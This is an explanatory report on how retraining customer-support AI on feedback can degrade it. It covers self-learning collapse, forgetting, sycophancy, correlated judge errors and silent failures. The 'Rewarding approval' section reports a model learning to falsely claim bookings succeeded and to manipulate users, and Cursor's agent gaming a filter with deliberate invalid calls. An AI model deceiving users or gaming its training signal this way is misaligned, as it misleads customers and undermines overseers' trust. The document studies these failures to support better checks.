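NVIDIA's team had people check its judge model's corrections before retraining the router. A company that skips such checks can make its model worse with every update. Training on wrong labels teaches the model to repeat its failures, and training on examples from only a few topics can make it worse at the others. If training rewards customers' approval, the model may learn to please them even when that makes its answers less accurate.

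### Training on failures by mistake

Kongsilp (2026), in *Learning through Discernment*, studied what happens when a small model learns from its own work every night. The study covers 127 simulated runs, the longest lasting a year. The models, Qwen3 with 0.6 or 1.7 billion parameters, are small enough for a phone. Each simulated day went as follows:

1. The model attempted 30 tasks, and a simulated user reacted to each attempt in words.
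2. A judge, which differed between experiments, chose the attempts to learn from. Kongsilp calls these lessons.
3. Overnight, software fine-tuned a small set of added weights on the new lessons and some recent ones.
4. At regular intervals, usually every morning in the shorter runs, the model took an exam on fixed tasks that never entered its training.

Most runs used WebShop, a simulated online shop where the model must find and buy a product that matches a request. Before training, the 0.6-billion-parameter model scored about 13 out of 100. The first experiment compared five conditions, with four or five completed runs each.

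| What decided which attempts became lessons | Average exam score on day 14 |
|---|---|
| The true outcome | 63 |
| The customer's stated verdict, read without error | 42 |
| The model's own judgment | 27 |
| The model's own judgment after hearing the customer | 23 |
| Nothing (no training) | 14 |

The models that judged themselves improved at first. On day 7 they averaged 55 without the customer's words and 45 with them, but they then lost most of the gain. In five year-long runs, models that judged themselves after hearing the customer peaked at about 52 in the first week, were back at 15 by day 14 and ended the year at 5. A single run that used the true outcome stayed between 55 and 64 after its first two weeks. Kongsilp also tried four designs for the added weights, including ones meant to protect old learning, and scores fell with all of them.

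Failed attempts among the training examples are the most likely cause. Across 97 WebShop runs, the share of failures in the first 14 days had a rank correlation of −0.81 with the exam score on day 14. (At −1, a run with more failures among its training examples would always have ended with a lower score.) Part of this correlation is circular, because a model that has collapsed produces only failures, which raise the share. The correlation was also weaker, at −0.61, without the runs that used the true outcome, and among the self-judging runs alone, the share of failures was a poor predictor of which runs would end well. The self-judging runs also differed from the true-outcome runs in their training, because they included second attempts at failed tasks and used comparisons between the two attempts.

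The first night gives cleaner evidence because all the models start at about the same level. In 20 of the runs, a separate model chose the lessons by reading customers' reactions. In seven of these runs, the model was trained on a failed attempt on the first night, and six of the seven ended at 3 or below. Twelve of the other thirteen ended at 28 or above, and the exception never accepted a lesson. There were at most six lessons on the first night, so a single bad one could make up much of that night's training.

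In WebShop, the models learned little more than to finish a purchase. They bought something in 19% of exam tasks before training and in 99% after two weeks of learning from true outcomes, but their purchases matched the requests no better. The models that collapsed had mostly stopped buying. A support model that already completes most of its tasks would probably not collapse after one bad example, though it could still learn a bad habit from many of them.

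### Polite customers and unclear feedback

The bad training examples from the first night were often failed conversations that the shopper ended politely. In one run, a shopper asked for men's loafers in size 6.5 for under $60, and the model bought nothing. The shopper replied, "thank you so much for trying to help me!" and left. The reaction reader gave this reply the top score, so the model trained on the failed attempt. Three of the five runs with that version of the reader collapsed after training on one to three such conversations.

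In Kongsilp's next version, the reader first checks whether the reaction is a clear verdict on the result, and scores it only if it is. Sarcasm, silence, thanks for the effort and "I guess that'll do" don't count, so the model isn't trained on them. On recorded reactions, the share of give-ups and polite complaints that the reader mistook for success fell from 15.8% to 1.0%. It also recognized fewer plain acceptances, 59% instead of 70%. The comparison somewhat overstates the improvement, because the new version's labeling guide included an example almost identical to the loafers farewell.

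Abstaining helped only for a while. Four of the five runs with the new reader scored between 53 and 60 on day 14, close to the 63 reached with true outcomes. By day 60 they had fallen to between 9 and 22, although at most 10% of their lessons were failures. They had only about two lessons a day, compared with 20 for the runs that used true outcomes. Having so few lessons may explain the decline, but Kongsilp didn't test a true-outcome run limited to two lessons a day, which would settle the question.

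A retailer could apply the same rule by leaving a conversation out of the training data unless the customer clearly said the result was right or wrong. Leaving it out seems better than guessing its label, especially in the first rounds of retraining, when there are few examples to outweigh a mistake.

### When the customer can't see the outcome

In the shop experiments, the simulated customer always knew whether the purchase was right, but many real customers don't. If the support model sends a refund to the wrong payment method, the customer may not notice for weeks.

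Kongsilp tested this on τ²-bench, where the simulated customer sees the conversation but not the company's database. The models served 30 airline and retail customers a day for 30 days, and the stricter reader chose which conversations to train on. It correctly judged that the customers were grateful, but they were often grateful for something that hadn't happened. One customer asked to cancel all upcoming flights, and the model didn't complete the task, but the customer thanked it and said that was all they needed. Of the 444 conversations the reader accepted, 355 (80%) were failures.

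The table gives the share of exam tasks completed before and after the 30 days. Each row is an average of three runs. No model practiced telecom tasks.

| Model and source of lessons | Airline | Retail | Telecom | Lessons that were real successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion, customer reactions | 25% → 2% | 11% → 3% | 33% → 8% | 20% |
| 1.7 billion, true outcomes | 28% → 35% | 11% → 6% | 32% → 10% | 100% |
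| 0.6 billion, customer reactions | 35% → 35% | 5% → 5% | 31% → 17% | 20% |
| 0.6 billion, true outcomes | 32% → 32% | 5% → 5% | 32% → 12% | 100% |

The exams were small, so changes of less than about 10 points could be due to chance. The experiment also had no comparison run without training. The clearest effect was on the airline tasks, where the larger model almost never succeeded after learning from customers' thanks.

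The 80% figure partly reflects how weak these models were, since they failed most of their tasks. A better model would fail less often, so customers would thank it for fewer failures. But customers' reactions can also be misleading. Before training, the reader approved 50% of successful retail conversations and 6% of failed ones. For the airline, it approved only 6% of successes and 30% of failures, perhaps because the right answer to some airline requests is a refusal. If a much better model succeeded 95% of the time and these approval rates stayed the same, failures would make up less than 1% of the retail lessons but 21% of the airline lessons, four times their share of all conversations. The rates are rough because the reader approved only 34 of 292 conversations in that check.

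Interpreting the customer's words more accurately can't fix this, because they don't contain the missing information. The company has to verify the outcome some other way, for example by having software check that the refund went to the payment method the customer chose. Kongsilp also suggests learning from what customers do later, such as returning an item or repeating a request, but these signals arrive late and Kongsilp hasn't tested them. If neither software nor later events can confirm an outcome, the safest choice is to leave the conversation out of the retraining data.

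Kongsilp simulated all of the users and wrote the shopper's behavior. Real customers may be more or less polite, and larger models may judge their own work better.

### Losing old skills

Training on correct lessons can also make a model worse. In the τ²-bench runs that learned only from real successes, the larger model's overall exam score fell from 23% to 13%. About three quarters of its lessons came from airline conversations, because it succeeded at those more often. It improved on airline tasks and got worse at telecom, while its drop in retail was small enough to be chance. Training only on successes tends to favor the tasks a model already does well.

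Researchers call this loss catastrophic forgetting. The weights that store a new skill also support old ones, so changing them for one task can make the model worse at another. *TSRL* (Fu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) measured this in a 7-billion-parameter model that had learned the shopping task WebShop and then trained on a simulated household game. It compared supervised fine-tuning, in which the model copies expert examples, with reinforcement learning, in which the model makes its own attempts and training makes the better-scoring ones more likely.

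| Training on the household game | Shop tasks completed (old skill) | Household tasks completed (new skill) |
|---|---|---|
| Before | 64% | 24% |
| Copying examples | 29% | 64% |
| Reinforcement | 65% | 78% |
| Copying, then reinforcement | 59% | 84% |
| Reinforcement, with examples only where the model fails | 68% | 85% |

Training the model to copy examples reduced its shop performance by more than half, while reinforcement preserved it. The usual explanation is that copying pushes the model toward every detail of the expert's behavior, including details unlike its usual output, whereas reinforcement strengthens behavior the model already produces some of the time. The last row shows the method that Fu and colleagues propose, in which the model tries each task eight times and training uses the expert's example only if all eight attempts fail.

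The damage varies a lot. When the order was reversed, copying lowered the household score only from 74% to 69%. Reinforcement doesn't always protect old skills. After a 32-billion-parameter model trained on web research, its score on a 2024 mathematics competition fell from 18.4% to 13.3% with reinforcement and to 11.3% with copying. Reinforcement raised its score on the 2025 competition. Each competition has only 30 problems, so these results are noisy. Reinforcement also needs a trustworthy score for each attempt, and a support desk that scores attempts by customers' thanks would have the previous problem again.

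An agent can forget how to do tasks even when its model's weights don't change. Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Do Self-Evolving Agents Forget?*, had GPT-5.1 repeatedly rewrite a customer-service agent's workflow to fix its failures on complex τ²-bench tasks. The rewrites added more and more checks, some of which rejected valid actions. The final workflow completed 42% of simple tasks and 24% of complex ones, compared with 53% and 33% when the researchers told the optimizer to preserve key behaviors of the original workflow. A team that adds a new instruction after every complaint could end up with the same problem.

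For weights, Yu and colleagues used a standard penalty on changing those that matter for old tasks:

total loss = loss on new examples + λ × ½ Σ Fᵢ (new weightᵢ − old weightᵢ)²

Here F estimates how important each weight is to the old tasks, and λ sets how strongly to protect those tasks. If two weights each move by 0.1 and their importance is 10 and 0.1, their terms in the sum are 0.05 and 0.0005, so training will tend to move the second more. After training on three medical subjects in turn, two small models scored only 0.1 to 1.4 percentage points higher with the penalty than without it.

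The other common remedy is replay, which means mixing old training examples with new ones, as Airbnb did with some success. Its effect depends on which examples a company replays. Kongsilp's system replayed the 150 most recent ones, which didn't balance the topics. Replay can also preserve mistakes. One collapsed run kept training on its bad examples and stayed at zero for 60 days. Kongsilp recommends balancing the replayed examples across skills but hasn't tested whether this prevents the narrowing. If three quarters of the retailer's new examples are about returns, it would make sense to add checked conversations about delivery, accounts and warranties. It would also make sense to delete any example that later turns out to be wrong.

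None of this would be visible without a fixed test. Kongsilp's exams used tasks that the models never trained on, including some from telecom, which the models never practiced. A retailer's release gate needs such a set for every topic, with a separate score for each, because a gain on returns can hide a loss on warranties in a combined score. Each set also needs to be large, since one failure among 40 tasks lowers the score by 2.5 points. Even with 400 tasks and a success rate of 90%, chance can move the score by about 3 points either way. Staff should never add these tasks to the training data, even when the model fails them, or the score will stop measuring how the model handles new customers. They should update the expected answers when a policy changes, or the test will count an outdated return deadline as correct.

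### Rewarding approval

A model trained on customer ratings can learn to get good ratings without giving good service. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained Llama-3-8B, a small and now old model, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one test, the model had to book a ticket, but the booking tool returned an error. Users tended to give bad ratings when the model told them about the error, but they couldn't see the tool's output themselves. Over several rounds of training, the model learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded.

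The researchers then had another language model remove harmful conversations from the training data. This stopped the false claims about bookings, but the support model learned to talk users out of the trip instead, which the filter was worse at detecting. In a separate test with a therapy-style chatbot, only 2% of the users rewarded harmful advice, and the model learned to give it to them while responding appropriately to the others. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language often showed little change. Checking the model's statements against its tool calls would catch the false booking claims but not subtle attempts to influence a user's decision.

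Cursor, which retrains its coding agent Composer on signals from live use, had a related problem. It discarded training examples that contained invalid tool calls, and Composer learned to produce invalid calls deliberately. The company argues that live training makes such tricks easier to expose, because real users want their tasks done and so each trick becomes a bug report. That is plausible for programmers, who can run the code, but less reassuring for customers who can't see whether a refund went through.

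The timing of ratings also matters. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studied shopping assistants trained on simulated ratings, then tested them with 200 people. Participants had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and had to rely on the assistant for product details. One assistant had learned from ratings given right after the conversation. People rated it 3.74 out of 5 before learning whether the product met their requirement and 2.65 afterward, and the regret rate, based on whether buyers chose to return the item, was 64%. The other had learned from ratings given after the evaluator saw a simulated outcome. People rated it 3.69 before and 3.71 afterward, and the regret rate was 23%.

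The two assistants' immediate ratings were almost identical, so a company that looked only at those would have had no reason to prefer the honest one. The man who was promised 60 days would probably also have given a good rating on the first day and a terrible one on day 45. A shop can't simulate every outcome well, but it can wait to label a conversation about a return until it has accepted or refused the parcel.

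Even without a hidden outcome, people can rate a more accurate assistant lower. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) had about 400 people discuss policy questions or revise emails with versions of GPT-5.4-mini that had been given different instructions. The version told to put accuracy before agreement got significantly lower ratings for respect and satisfaction than the others. On a separate factual test in which a user kept pushing for a wrong answer, that version was right 82% of the time, compared with 60% for the version without special instructions and 9% for the most flattering one. The flattering versions were rated no better than the one without special instructions, so people seem to have penalized disagreement more than they rewarded flattery. Neither task was customer service, but support models also have to give people unwelcome answers, for example that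 they can't have a refund.

A model can also learn sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users and agree with them, from training that doesn't use ratings. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) measured sycophancy at successive stages of training in three open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Most of it was present before the models were trained on preferences between answers. Preference training raised it in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. A company that fine-tunes on its employees' replies should therefore check those for excessive agreement too. Ratings can still increase sycophancy, depending on which signal a company adds and how much weight it gets.

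### The GPT-4o rollback

The best-known case in live use involved ChatGPT, a general assistant rather than a customer-service system, which 500 million people used each week at the time. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that an April 2025 update to GPT-4o caused the model to flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive actions.

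OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals at once, such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT, and changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. This was an early assessment, and OpenAI published no figures for how much each change contributed. Its earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

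Before release, the model did well on test questions, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that its behavior felt slightly off, but none of the release tests measured sycophancy specifically, and OpenAI relied on the test and trial results over the testers' impressions. The user trial was a weak check for sycophancy because it relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of signal the new training had rewarded, so a model that had learned to please people would do well.

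The release began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the model's standing instructions, which quickly reduced the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI then added sycophancy tests to its release process and said it would block a release over problems with deception, reliability or personality, even if the ratings looked good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing and users' long-term satisfaction.

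## Failures that raise no alarm

OpenAI could tell within three days that its April 2025 update had gone wrong. A support desk's failures can last much longer, because some of them score low on uncertainty, pass the judge and satisfy the customer. These failures get past different steps of the monitoring loop, so different kinds of evidence can reveal them.

### Ten samples that agree on the wrong deadline

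Suppose software checks the 60-day answer by sampling it ten times. Every sample gives 60 days in varying words, so the semantic entropy is zero. Token probabilities don't help either, because the model only has to copy the number 60 from its input. The error therefore gets past the scoring step, and taking a hundred samples wouldn't change that.

*When Confidence Takes the Wrong Path* (Julka, 2026) measured how often a model's sampled answers agree when they are wrong. One test question asked which pharaoh is honored by a temple in front of the Osireion, an ancient Egyptian monument. The correct answer is Seti I, but the search found the neighboring temple of Ramesses II, and all five samples named Ramesses. Across six sets of medical and general questions, all five samples agreed in 59% of the wrong answers from an ordinary retrieval system and 42% of those from a system that searches a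 network of linked facts. Julka treats these figures as upper limits on how often bad retrieval is the cause, since a model can also repeat a mistake it learned in training.

Comparing the answer with the retrieved text would have caught the wrong pharaoh, because the passages contradicted it. Julka also tried a strict rule that accepts an answer only if the samples agree, the text supports it and the linked facts lead to it. Of the accepted answers, 91.9% were correct, compared with 69.7% of all answers. But the rule accepted only 7.7% of all answers. At that rate, the retailer would have about 92,300 conversations a week left for somebody else to handle. The rule also wouldn't stop the 60-day answer, because last year's page fully supports it.

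Other uncertainty methods have the same problem as semantic entropy. *Why Uncertainty Estimation Methods Fall Short in RAG* (Soudani, Kanoulas and Hasibi, 2025) sets out five conditions that an uncertainty score should meet when the input includes retrieved documents, and reports that no existing method met all five.

To find the error, the shop needs information that the model doesn't have. Ordinary code can compare the version of each retrieved page with a list of current versions and flag any answer based on an old one. Every morning, staff can also ask the live system a few questions whose answers they know, such as how long a customer has to return an item. If the system wrongly answers "60 days," they learn of the error before most of that day's customers write in. The morning check covers only the questions that somebody thought to include.

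### Confident mistakes about facts the model knows

A model can also be confidently wrong without a bad document. Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, looked for cases where a model knows the right answer and still gives a wrong one with high certainty. They proceeded in three steps:

1. They asked trivia questions six times each and kept those that the model got right every time.
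2. They asked the same questions again after a short introduction. In one version, a child asks for help with a big school project. In another, two students named Alice and Bob are preparing for a hard test, and the text contains a few spelling mistakes.
3. They counted how many of the new wrong answers were above a certainty threshold. They measured certainty by the probability of the first token, by its lead over the second most likely token, and by semantic entropy.

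Between 10% and 40% of the wrong answers were above the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones. Further training to follow instructions made the problem worse. About 20% of the original Mistral model's wrong answers had a probability of at least 0.5, while about 20% of the instruction-trained version's wrong answers had a probability of at least 0.9.

The confident errors under the two introductions overlapped more than chance would predict. For Mistral on one set of questions, the overlap was 28%, compared with 5% for randomly chosen errors. The usual remedy is to withhold an answer when the model is uncertain, but all three versions tested let many wrong answers through. The version based on agreement among samples did worst.

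*HACK*, a follow-up by Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), used more ordinary introductions, which human raters judged to be neutral. Even a request for accuracy could cause an error. Llama-3.1-8B correctly named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but changed its answer to the Arctic fox when told to be "truthful and meticulously accurate." Of the questions that the models had previously answered correctly six times out of six, they got about 4% to 14% wrong, depending on the model and the wording. On average, between 9% and 43% of these errors were made with high certainty.

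The *HACK* study also compared remedies for confident errors. Prompting, such as asking the model to reflect on its answer, worked worst. Withholding uncertain answers did somewhat better, though much worse than its results on errors in general suggest. Probes on the model's activations did better still. The best probe was trained with extra confident errors, but it beat the existing methods by only 1% to 5%, and many confident errors remained.

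These experiments all used small open models that answered trivia questions in a few words, so the percentages are weak evidence about a current support model. The 60-day answer is also a different kind of error. The model never learned the right deadline, so a probe that detects conflicts with the model's own knowledge would probably find none. For errors that do depend on wording, asking the question again in plain words may help more than sampling the same wording ten times. The plain question always produced the right answer in these experiments, but only because the researchers selected questions for which it did.

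Larger models can also give the same wrong answer repeatedly. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analyzed 265,000 answers that 53 members of a graduate course collected from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models. On very hard science questions, at least 80% of GPT-4.1's samples gave the same answer in 77% of cases, and that answer was wrong in 48% of those cases. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini was less consistent but slightly more accurate. In a small check on 48 of the questions, the newer Claude Opus 4.7 answered consistently on 88% and was wrong on 36% of those. Customers ask easier questions, so a much smaller share of the consistent answers would be wrong at a support desk. Some of the agreement may also come from a bias toward certain positions in a list of four options, which doesn't arise in free text.

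### When the judge makes the same mistake

A judge model should be the next check on a confident error that the uncertainty score misses. But the judge can fail for the same reason as the support model if both use the same source page. If that page is last year's returns policy, the judge will approve the outdated answer "60 days," however capable it is and whichever company trained it.

Models also share errors because they learn from similar data. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of hundreds of models to multiple-choice questions. On one public leaderboard with 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. On another, with 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did more accurate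 models, even those from different companies. A model that graded others against its own answers tended to overrate weaker models, because it marked shared mistakes as correct.

More recent judges show the same tendency. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested two judges of a different design, which write no text and only output a probability for each permitted verdict. The study took the 84 mistakes each judge was most confident about and compared them with three recent language models' verdicts on the same cases. The language models repeated the mistakes of the first judge, Jev, 96.0% of the time, compared with 50.3% expected if the errors were independent. They repeated those of the second, Perplexity's Decider, 86.5% of the time, compared with an expected 47.9%. Some of these mistakes may be matters of taste, because the human raters had disagreed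 with one another on most of Jev's. Still, passing Jev's uncertain verdicts to one of these language models never improved accuracy by more than 2.7 percentage points over the best single judge.

Adding more judges doesn't help much if their errors are correlated. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, which is close to checking an answer against a help article. The number of independent votes that a panel is worth is roughly

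effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, this gives 9 / 4.13, or about 2.2 votes. An endless supply of similar judges would be worth only 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent judges would all have been wrong on fewer than one. The panel was also no better than its best member, with 72.0% of its verdicts correct compared with 71.8%. The judges were mostly models from 2024 and 2025, and the "right" answer was the majority view of 100 people.

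It seems natural to choose a judge from a different company, but this may help less than expected. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, calculate how often two models accept the same false claim:

shared acceptance = p₁ × p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

If a support model and its judge each accept 10% of false claims about the shop's rules and their errors are independent, both accept the same false claim in 1% of cases. If their errors have a correlation of 0.3, this rises to 3.7% (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.1 × 0.9), nearly four times as many.

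Researchers read the verdicts of 15 open models from their internal activations. Pairs of models from different families had a correlation of 0.26, compared with 0.36 for pairs from the same family. But the share of false claims that both models accepted was only slightly lower for different-family pairs, at 8.9% compared with 9.8%, and with another way of reading the activations it was slightly higher. Each model's accuracy mattered more than its family, so a shop would do better to pick the most accurate judge it can find than the one least related to the model being checked.

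Gorbett and colleagues also describe a test that doesn't require knowing the correct answers. It involves asking both models about a claim and its opposite, such as "a customer can return a kettle on day 45" and "a customer cannot return a kettle on day 45." If both models accept both claims, they share at least one error. But two models that answer from last year's page would accept the first claim and reject the second. Their answers would be wrong but consistent, so the test would miss the error.

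Other evidence suggests that judge models often make different mistakes. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) compared the mistakes of Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 when they checked other agents' work. The overlap was only 16.1% for research tasks and 20.6% for coding. These figures don't prove that the errors are independent. If two judges each got 20% of cases wrong independently, the cases both got wrong would make up only about 11% of those that either got wrong. *C2-Faith* (2026) planted errors in chains of reasoning and found little overlap among those that three judges missed, so combining the judges might catch over 98% of the errors. It would also combine their false alarms, and one of the three flagged 29.6% of the sound chains.

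Disagreement from a second model can also help detect errors when the first model is confident. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) found that, among the 5% of answers with the lowest uncertainty by the model's own measure, other models disagreed more with the wrong answers than with the right ones. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) measured how low a probability a second model assigned to the first model's answer. On a broad multiple-choice exam, this predicted errors better than the first model's own entropy for 12 of 15 pairs of models.

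A second model seems worth having to catch errors that come from training, though a company shouldn't treat its approval as independent confirmation. When an error comes from a faulty document, the second model helps only if it reads the current policy.

### Twenty-two silent incidents in one system

In the failures above, the detectors run properly and find nothing. In other cases the system produces an error message, but nobody sees it or the detector is broken. Wei Wu's *When Errors Become Narratives* is the most detailed record of these cases. It covers a personal assistant that Wu runs, which is built on language models. The assistant handles chat messages, maintains a collection of notes and runs about 40 scheduled jobs, such as an evening digest.

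Over eight weeks in 2026, Wu documented 22 incidents in which the system failed while its automatic checks showed no problem. They went unnoticed for between 13 hours and 60 days. A person reading the system's output found about 70% of them, often because something seemed slightly off, such as a digest that looked shallow.

In one incident, a malformed character in scraped text caused a request to fail, and the software saved the error messages where it normally kept research findings. A language model, asked to find connections among the findings, wrote a confident analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis" (Hugging Face is a website that hosts AI models). There was no crisis, but the report arrived on schedule and looked like any other. Something similar could happen at the retailer if the order system returned an error message and the support model told the customer that the courier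 had a backlog.

In the 13-hour incident, the assistant wrote notes in a file whose name had a special meaning for the surrounding software. From then on, it answered every message with a code that meant "nothing to report." The software removed this code before sending replies, so the user received none, although every component was working as designed.

The 60-day incident was a failed backup. The operating system was blocking both disk access and the diagnostic tools, which returned empty results that the system recorded as normal.

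Sixty-seven of the checks had never worked. A mismatch in field names made them run empty code, so they passed every time for months. Wu discovered this by introducing a fault that a new check was supposed to catch and seeing that nothing happened. A retailer can do the same each week by inserting a made-up conversation with a known wrong answer and checking that it reaches a reviewer. If it doesn't, something between the detector and the review queue is broken. Alerts also need a route that doesn't depend on the system they monitor. During a nine-hour outage, three separate alarms failed, one because a filter was suppressing messages during quiet hours.

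Wu also reviewed whether the existing checks could have caught the first 15 incidents. They would have fully prevented none and given a partial early warning of two. In 12 cases, nobody had thought to check for that kind of problem. Wu added new checks after each incident and judged that in 13 cases (87%) they would block at least half of any recurrence. The 87% covers only checks written after the failure was known.

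The lesson was of little use until it became an automatic check. Two days after Wu corrected a missing line of code in one place, an automated tool made the same mistake in eight other places. By the end of the study, no problem had recurred after an automatic scan covered all problems of its type.

One person operated this system and classified the incidents, together with an AI model that helped build the system and write the paper, and nobody independent checked the classification. The operator may have been unusually attentive, which would raise the share of failures found by a person. The study also leaves out failures that nobody had noticed by the end, so some may have gone undetected for more than 60 days. The percentages may not apply to a company's support desk, where thousands of customers see the output but no single person sees much of it. The finding about broken alarms seems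 more likely to apply there, because any large system has parts that can fail in this way.

### Customers who give up

The failures described so far keep bad conversations out of the review queue. The software can also record a bad conversation as a success in the company's statistics if it counts a conversation as resolved whenever the customer leaves without asking for a human. This error affects the outcome field in the log and every decision based on it.

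Suppose that of 1,000 customers, 600 get a correct answer, 100 believe a wrong one, 100 give up and 200 reach an employee. A dashboard that counts every conversation without a handoff as resolved shows a resolution rate of 80%, although the model helped only 60% of customers. If the shop then makes the handoff button harder to find, and 50 customers who would have reached an employee give up instead, the rate rises to 85%, so judging a team by this rate would reward it for making the service worse.

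*When Your AI Support Tool Isn't Actually Supporting Your Customers* describes a case at CraftedStays, a small firm that makes booking websites for property hosts. Intercom's dashboard reported that its AI support tool, Fin, had resolved 84.5% of the conversations it was involved in over 60 days. The firm's founder exported the conversations and had Claude grade them, and by that count Fin had handled only 11.5% correctly without human help.

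The two percentages aren't comparable because the first is 87 of 103 conversations and the second is about 31 of all 270 that the founder exported. Even if all 31 were among the 103, Fin would have handled only 30% of those correctly. But the recount also found that humans had corrected Fin in 177 conversations, far more than the 103 in which the dashboard shows it taking part. At least one source must have counted Fin's involvement wrongly, and the founder doesn't report checking Claude's grading. The example is a good reason for a company to recount its own figures, but it is weak evidence of how well Fin works elsewhere.

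T-Tech's second live test gives firmer evidence. Within 48 hours, 28.9% of the new system's customers came back, although only 19.2% of conversations involved an operator. If each conversation was with a different customer, at least 9.7% of all customers came back after a conversation counted as closed, even if everyone who reached an operator also came back. That is about 12% of closed conversations. Some of these customers probably had a new question, so the 12% isn't a failure rate.

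Counting repeat contacts also misses some dissatisfied customers. In the Alibaba experiment, customers whose chats the AI finished alone gave lower ratings than similar customers served by human workers, but they weren't clearly more likely to write again. Customer satisfaction doesn't prove success either, since simulated customers often thanked Kongsilp's models even when the task had failed.

When software can confirm an outcome, such as a refund or a delivery, a company can wait for that confirmation before counting the conversation as resolved. For other conversations, staff can read a random sample of those marked "resolved" and publish the share that were actually resolved beside the dashboard's figure. It also helps to report customers who leave without saying whether their problem was solved as a separate group.

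### Two cases that customers exposed

When Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that customers who had already traveled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of their ticket's issue date. The reply linked to a page on the same website where the airline stated that it did not give the reduction after travel. Moffatt bought full-price tickets, flew and applied for the difference, which the airline refused to pay.

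The error came to light because the customer relied on the answer and had kept a screenshot. Moffatt sent it to the airline in February 2023, and an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words." The airline still didn't refund the difference, so Moffatt went to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the tribunal rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. It found that the airline had been negligent and ordered it to pay about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees.

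According to the decision, Air Canada gave no information about the nature of its chatbot. It may have been an older scripted system with no uncertainty score to compute. Either way, comparing the reply with the page it linked to would have exposed the contradiction. The refund department also had a clue months before the airline saw the screenshot, because a customer was applying under a rule that didn't exist. If staff had asked where the customer got that idea, they might have found the chatbot's answer earlier.

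The second case involved a support bot that did use AI, run by the coding-tool maker Cursor. Benj Edwards reported for Ars Technica in April 2025 that switching computers logged some users out. One of them wrote to support and got an email from "Sam," which said that a new security policy limited each subscription to one device. The bot had made up the policy, and nothing in the email showed that a bot had written it.

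The user posted the reply on Reddit, and others announced that they were canceling their subscriptions. A Cursor employee wrote there that the policy didn't exist and that the answer came from an AI support bot. A Cursor cofounder apologized publicly, said the user had received a refund, and promised to label AI replies to support emails.

The logouts came from a recent software change meant to make sessions more secure. The bot's answer told people reporting a bug that the product was working as intended. This gave customers who believed it no reason to write again, and the company lost their bug reports. A check for supporting documents could have flagged the reply, since no document contained the policy. A daily count of support emails by topic might also have shown a jump in questions about logouts, even if every reply had looked fine.
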